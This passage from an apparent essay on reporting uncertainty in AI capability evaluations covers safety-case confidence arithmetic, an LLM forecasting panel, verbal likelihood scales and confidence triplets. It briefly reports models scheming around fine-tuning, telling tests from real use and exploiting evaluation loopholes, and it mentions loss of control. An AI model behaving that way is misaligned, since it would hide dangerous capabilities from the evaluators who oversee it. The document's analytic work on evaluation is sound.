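With a prior of 5% and a miss rate of 90%, the institute could write "almost no chance" even though the test had lowered its estimate by only half a percentage point. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for assessing safety cases, addresses this problem by comparing the probability of a claim before and after considering the evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

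*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an existing template for an inability argument about cyber misuse. The argument's main claim is that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In Assurance 2.0, the developer breaks this claim into smaller ones backed by evidence, looks for reasons to doubt each step, and then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Barrett and colleagues use "confidence" for the probability that an argument supports its claim, so their percentages are closer to what ICD 203 calls likelihood.

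They worked through a small part of the argument. No test can cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so this part relies on the developer noticing a new kind of attack and taking the system offline within seven days. For each claim, they assigned one hypothetical probability to the claim given its evidence and another to the assumption linking that evidence to the claim.

| Claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of the linking assumption |
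|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day | 60% | 80% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| The developer takes the system offline within a day | 80% | 70% |

They gave a further 80% to the assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay. They then combined the seven figures in two ways:

- The product method multiplies them, which gives about 17%. It assumes that the claims are independent.
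- The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each one is false, here 150%, and subtracts the total from 100%. The result is a minimum that holds even if the claims are related. Here it is below zero, so Barrett and colleagues counted it as zero.

For this part alone to reach 95%, each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Barrett and colleagues thought that would be extremely hard, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

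#### A panel of language models

They also tried to make the individual probabilities less subjective with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with assigned roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if its estimates were close enough.

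On 100 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight objections to the cyber argument. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 68% for the objection that combined test scores miss real capabilities. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning.

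When Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times, the answers to each question typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. They count this consistency as an advantage, and it does let outsiders repeat the process. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, just as 600 attempts with one set-up reveal little about what that set-up misses. Barrett and colleagues suggest using human experts for now, alone or with models.

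#### The difficulties they found

Some of the difficulties come from the calculation. The same staff and budget may support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so the claims are unlikely to be independent. Each added claim that is less than certain lowers the result, so a more thorough safety case can have a lower figure. Barrett and colleagues suggest using different lines of evidence for the same claim, so that more evidence can raise the probability.

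Even if the arithmetic were perfect, the developer would still have to estimate the risk from an attack that nobody can yet describe before accepting a doubt about whether monitoring would catch a new kind of attack.

Barrett and colleagues concluded, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that the figures are more useful for comparisons than as absolute probabilities. In their example, resolving a doubt about monitoring would raise the total from 17% to 25%, while resolving one about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. A developer could use this comparison to decide which doubt to investigate first, even if none of the three totals is accurate.

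A model can be incapable even if the argument for its inability fails, so a low total also doesn't mean that the system is probably dangerous. In the network-attack example, the argument from 60 failures needs the three assumptions in *Declare and Justify*, about threats, stand-in tasks and elicitation. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that the argument fails. If any false assumption would make the test miss a capable model, the miss rate is also 27%. With the 30% prior, the chance that the model is capable is then about 10%.

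### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The obvious objection to these calculations is that the prior and the miss rate are guesses, so a result of 17.6% is falsely precise. Many people who work on safety cases share this worry. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

But an evaluator who uses a verbal term makes the same guesses without showing them. Kent described the analyst's job as first deciding how likely an attack was and then finding words to convey that judgement. An evaluator who starts from a prior of 30% and writes "very unlikely" under ICD 203 is committed to a miss rate between about 12 and 58%, even if she has never thought about it. If a colleague thinks the test misses 80% of capable models, the two can discover that they disagree only once someone states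 a miss rate.

The reply does not fully answer the objection. An experienced evaluator may judge the final probability better than she can judge its components, and the formula would then make her estimate worse. A verbal term also covers a range of probabilities, so the decimal in 17.6% is useful only for letting readers check the arithmetic.

The institute could publish the range with its assumptions, as in "a 4 to 28% chance that the model is capable, assuming a prior of 30% and a miss rate of 10 to 90%". Readers would then be unlikely to mistake the figure for a measurement, and a reader with a different prior could work out her own answer. For a single verbal term, the institute could use the IPCC's "unlikely", which at 0 to 33% covers the whole range. Under ICD 203 it would have to choose among three terms, because the range overlaps all of them.

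### When the lowest term is too coarse

Whether "almost no chance" means 1% or 5% hardly matters for most judgements, but it matters a great deal if the harm would be very severe. Suppose that a model with the capability would cause an average loss of £10 billion, and that safeguards costing £100 million would prevent it. The safeguards are worth having if the probability that the model has the capability is above 1%. "Remote chance" on the PHIA yardstick covers probabilities from above 0 to about 5%, so the developer can't decide from that term alone whether to pay for them. The expected loss is £10 million at 0.1% and £500 million at 5%.

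ICD 203 has no term for an estimate of 0.1%, and "almost no chance" would overstate the risk at least tenfold.

Emergency planners already use finer divisions. The UK government, in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), sorts risks into five likelihood bands: under 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and over 25%. The three lowest would all be "remote chance" on the yardstick. The bands apply over a fixed period of two years for malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, and five years for others, because malicious threats can change faster.

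The Record reported two examples from an earlier edition of the register. The government put the chance of a radiation release from an overseas nuclear site at less than 0.2%, and the chance of a failure of the national electricity transmission system at 1 to 5%. It rated the consequences of both as catastrophic. Both risks would have received the same term on the yardstick, although the transmission failure was at least five times as likely as the radiation release.

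Finer terms would not make the evidence from failed tests stronger. To get from a prior of 30% to 0.1%, the institute would need a miss rate of about 0.23%. Demonstrating that rate at the 95% confidence level would take tests on nearly 1,300 hidden-capability models without a single miss. A figure below 1% will therefore usually depend on a very low prior, for example because the model is small and no model of its size has come close to having the skill. An institute that uses the lowest bands should explain where that prior came from, since the failed test can account for only a small part of the result.

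## Proposals for a shared vocabulary in AI

An evaluator who estimates a 4 to 28% chance that a model has a capability still has to put that estimate into words, and for now developers and institutes mostly choose their own terms. The quickest remedy would be to adopt an existing scale. Some AI safety researchers have proposed using the IPCC's ten likelihood terms, especially in position papers and writing for the public.

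### Borrowing the IPCC's terms

The list has the four low-end terms already compared with the other scales, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "unlikely", then "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%) and five terms for higher probabilities:

- more likely than not: above 50%
- likely: 66 to 100%
- very likely: 90 to 100%
- extremely likely: 95 to 100%
- virtually certain: 99 to 100%

The argument for using the IPCC's terms in AI safety rests partly on the field's resemblance to climate science. Both fields are publicly contested, and the disputes mix real scientific disagreement, honest confusion and bad faith. Fixed terms might help the many people who are honestly confused. Scientists who disagree can work with numbers, and people who argue in bad faith don't care about definitions. Adopting an existing scale also leaves less to argue about than creating a new one, and the IPCC has used and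 revised its terms for decades under scrutiny from hostile readers.

Long use doesn't show that readers understand the terms, though. In the 17-language experiment that Budescu summarised, most estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges. The proposal partly avoids this problem by favouring plain numbers in more than half of all cases. The terms are for sentences where a phrase reads more naturally, and even there the writer can put the range in brackets after the term, the format that worked best in the experiments with readers.

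The author's main doubt is that no term on the list separates 1% from 0.01%, a distinction AI safety researchers sometimes need to make. The author suggests giving a number in such cases. Other researchers pointed to alternative scales, such as the PHIA yardstick, which British civil servants already know, and a list of narrower terms whose ranges do not overlap. The author replied that researchers more often want to say "at least 66%" than "between 56 and 70%", and that anyone with such a narrow estimate can state the range.

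The IPCC's overlapping probability ranges work well for claims that a model lacks a capability. Repeated test failures may support an upper limit on the chance that the model has the capability without supporting a lower limit. The IPCC's "very unlikely" (0 to 10%) sets only an upper limit, whereas the same term in ICD 203 also implies a chance of at least 5%. Because the IPCC's wider terms also cover very small chances, writers would also need a rule to use the narrowest term they can defend.

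More seriously, the proposal adopts the IPCC's likelihood terms without its confidence terms or its conditions for stating a likelihood. An IPCC author who writes "very unlikely" should have high confidence in the estimate, but an AI developer who borrowed only the term could use it after one afternoon of testing. The proposal also explains the difference between "likely" and "very likely" as a difference in the writer's confidence. US intelligence agencies have been trying for decades to stop this confusion of likelihood with confidence.

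### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn (2026), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability, whether in words or numbers, is a poor answer to questions such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. "P(doom)" is slang for that probability.

He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die of which only three sides are known. One has a star on it and two are blank. Three questions about the next roll sound alike but have different answers:

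| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? | One side in six certainly has a star | 1/6, or 17% |
| How probable is a star? | One of the three known sides has a star | 1/3, or 33% |
| How plausible is a star? | Only two sides in six certainly have none | 4/6, or 67% |

Lohn calls the first answer Belief and the last one Plausibility. They differ because of ignorance about the three hidden sides. If someone revealed those sides, all three answers would be the same number. He argues that in questions about AI catastrophe, this kind of ignorance matters far more than randomness, and that a single probability doesn't show how much of it there is.

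He illustrates the problem of indirect, subjective and conflicting evidence with a courtroom example. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. The jury has no evidence about the murder except its judgement of her reliability. If she is reliable, Mustard did it, but if she isn't, her testimony is irrelevant, so the remaining 20% is not evidence that he is innocent. Ordinary probability would require the jury to divide that 20% between guilt and innocence without any basis for doing so. Then Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. The two accusations can't both be right, so Mrs Peacock's testimony now counts against Mustard only if she is reliable and Miss Scarlett is not, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%.

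To separate these, Lohn replaces the single probability with a "confidence triplet", written [C, N, I]. C is the certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C/(C + N). The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Two experts can give the same probability and mean very different things by it. In Lohn's example, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both correspond to a probability of 25%. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and finds catastrophe fairly implausible. The second has almost no evidence either way and finds catastrophe almost entirely plausible.

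People who give very different probabilities can also hold the same Belief. In a study that Lohn cites, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could hold a Belief of 0.05% and disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much is unknown.

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

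### The network attack as a triplet

The same form can hold an inability claim, with C as the certainty that the model is capable and N as the certainty that it is not. Take the 60 failed attempts at a network attack, with a miss rate of 50%. Nothing in the results suggests that the model is capable, so C is 0. In half the cases a test like this would have revealed the capability, and its failure then shows that the model lacks it. In the other half, the failure carries as little information as an unreliable witness. That gives

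[0, 0.5, 0.5].

The institute could write, "We have no evidence that the model can carry out the attack. Our evidence that it can't is 50% conclusive, and it remains 50% plausible that it can." An advantage over Bayes' rule is that the triplet contains no prior. The developer who started at 5% and the critic who started at 60% could both sign this statement, since they disagree about the prior and not about the test.

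A reader who does have a prior can add it. A prior of 30% is the triplet [0.3, 0.7, 0], because it leaves nothing to ignorance. Dempster's rule, one of the two methods that Lohn sets out for combining independent evidence, multiplies the parts that are compatible, discards those that conflict and rescales the rest. Here the part in favour of the capability is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the part against it is 0.7, and the result is

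0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7) ≈ 17.6%,

the same figure that Bayes' rule gave.

Without a prior, however, Lohn's formula for probability, C/(C + N), fails on inability claims. If all the evidence consists of failures, C is 0 and the probability is zero, however poor the test was. A test with a miss rate of 90% gives [0, 0.1, 0.9], with a Plausibility of 90% and a probability of zero. An evaluator who uses triplets should therefore report the evidence on each side and not convert it into a probability, because a probability of zero would be another unqualified "cannot".

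The method for combining results also matters. Suppose three evaluators each report [0, 0.5, 0.5]. If their tests are independent, the Plausibility that the model is capable falls to 0.5³, or 12.5%. If all three used the same agent software and prompts, they have in effect assessed the same evidence, and Lohn would use logarithmic pooling, which resembles averaging and here leaves the Plausibility at 50%.

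Then suppose a fourth evaluator sees a genuine success, [1, 0, 0]. When this result is combined with one of the failed tests, Dempster's rule gives [1, 0, 0], as it should. The other method, Yager's rule, treats conflict as ignorance and gives [0.5, 0, 0.5], so the institute would be only half certain of a capability the model has just demonstrated. Lohn acknowledges that no rule suits every case and that some produce paradoxical results.

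Readers can also use triplets to discount a claim made by someone with a stake in it. A developer's statement that a model "does not cross the threshold" amounts to [0, 1, 0]. An outsider who considers such statements 70% reliable would change that to [0, 0.7, 0.3], which leaves a Plausibility of 30% that the model does cross it. The 70% is a guess about the developer's record, which is easier to check than the model's hidden abilities.

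Lohn presents no experiment on whether readers would understand these terms, and many people would probably read "50% plausible" as "50% probable". He expects that the high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, which would be a poor outcome if it came from a misreading. He also concedes that analysts have had more practice estimating probabilities than estimating Belief.

His case against using probabilities is weaker for claims about capabilities than for claims about catastrophes. There have been too few AI catastrophes to find out which kind of estimate is more accurate. But evaluators regularly discover that a model can do something they thought it couldn't, so they could build up a record and check their probabilities against it.

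### Two international reports

The executive summary and introduction of the best-known international assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), use neither proposal. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Governments initiated the series so that institutions could act on AI risks in proportion to their "severity and likelihood". The two sections use "likely" and "plausible" without defining them. They contain no likelihood or confidence scale and do not explain why they lack one.

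Bengio and colleagues make their firmest inability claim about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They write that "[c]urrent systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. In the next sentence, they warn that models now more often tell tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This suggests that the miss rate has risen, which is a reason to doubt the unqualified "lack". A reader can't tell whether they had already allowed for the higher miss rate when they chose that word.

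"Current" also needs a date. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025 and appeared in February 2026. Someone who quotes the sentence a year later will seem to be describing newer models, which nobody had tested when the experts wrote it. "Systems released before December 2025" would have prevented this misreading.

The wording on biological weapons describes what testers could establish. According to the summary, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could help novices develop such weapons. According to the introduction, the developers were unable to "confidently" rule this out. The word "confidently" suggests that they might have ruled it out with less confidence, and neither the summary nor the introduction shows which version is right.

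The report does include capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD. But its executive summary calls three different outcomes for progress up to 2030 "plausible": that it will slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. Because the same word is used for all three, a policymaker learns only that the report rules none of them out.

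Summaries make the claims even less precise. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes current systems as perhaps showing early signs of the behaviours behind loss of control but "not yet highly capable", which could also describe a moderately capable system. The same summary mentions that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, which an IPCC author could have reported with the standard term "low agreement".

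The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in 2025. The main text of the panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) does not define a scale either. It lists seven areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". One is the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by private groups, where AI is lowering the expertise required but the extent of the danger is poorly understood. The list works like a confidence scale with a single level, because it shows which topics the panel lacks confidence about, but not how little confidence it has in those topics or how much it has in its other findings.

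The United Nations panel handles one kind of failed test better than the safety report does. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel didn't conclude that agents can't do a day's research work. It called such results "a floor, not a ceiling", because models had improved since the tests. The phrase gives no probability, but it makes clear that the results are likely to underestimate what agents can do.

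The panel may have no scale partly because it had little time. A speaker at the United Nations launch press conference said that the members, appointed in February, had written the text in about a month and a half. Forty scientists from different disciplines could hardly have agreed on definitions and applied them to every finding in that time. A scale applied in haste might also have been worse than none, since US intelligence analysts with much more practice still tend to choose "moderate" by default. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations press release, and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, expects the next annual report to inform an intergovernmental meeting in New York that May. If the panel wants a common scale, it has to choose one before its members start drafting.

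### Four ways to report the same result

The proposals and reports leave an evaluator with four basic options. Here is how each might look for the 60 failed attempts, with a prior of 30% and a miss rate that could be anywhere from 10 to 90%:

| Option | Wording |
|---|---|
| Verbal scale (the IPCC's) | It is unlikely that any available method would enable the model to complete the attack. |
| Number or range | There is a 4 to 28% chance that some available method would enable the model to complete the attack. |
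| Rating of the evidence | No available method would enable the model to complete the attack (limited evidence). |
| Plain report | The model failed all 60 attempts at one practice attack, with the institute's own agent software and no fine-tuning. |

**A verbal scale** is the easiest to adopt across many institutes. People who would refuse to write "15%" will write "unlikely", and the word is short enough to be kept in a summary or a minister's speech. Once every institute uses the same terms, someone can count how many of the models judged "unlikely" to have a capability turned out to have it. The drawback is that many readers will substitute their own sense of the word for the institute's.

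When a claim includes a number, readers can apply their own thresholds. A hospital that should act above 20% can see that a range of "4 to 28%" is too wide to tell whether it should act. Two evaluators who disagree can also see how far apart their estimates are.

The main drawback is that the figure looks like a test result, but it also depends on the prior. A developer whose policy required safeguards above 5% would have a strong incentive to find a prior that led to 4%, and a reader who saw only the final figure could not tell that this had happened. Publishing the prior and the miss rate next to the figure helps, but these are the first details people drop when they quote it.

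**Rating the evidence without a probability** is the honest choice when nobody has a defensible estimate of the miss rate, because the institute doesn't have to invent a figure. A rating of "limited evidence" also indicates that a different kind of test is needed, and it discourages readers from drawing a strong conclusion from a weak test. But the rating is compatible with almost any likelihood that the model lacks the capability, and a decision about safeguards can't wait for better evidence. The developer must then make a private estimate that outsiders can't question.

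A triplet such as [0, 0.5, 0.5] is more precise than a rating because it quantifies how much the test has established and how much it has left open. But it isn't a single probability, so it still needs a prior before it can support a decision that depends on one.

**A plain report** stays true even if another team gets the model to succeed next month, because the model will still have failed those 60 attempts. Anyone can redo the inference with a better estimate of the miss rate. Barnett and Thiergart's rule would require this kind of report when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind a broader claim. If the report included the details listed in the STREAM checklist, specialists would lose no information.

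Other readers would lose a good deal, because a plain report leaves the conclusion to people who don't know, as the evaluators do, how hard the evaluators tried, which shortcuts they closed and where the model got stuck. It also does not prevent the broader claim. A journalist or a minister who reads "failed all 60 attempts" will probably say that the model can't do it, without any guidance from the evaluators on how uncertain that claim is.
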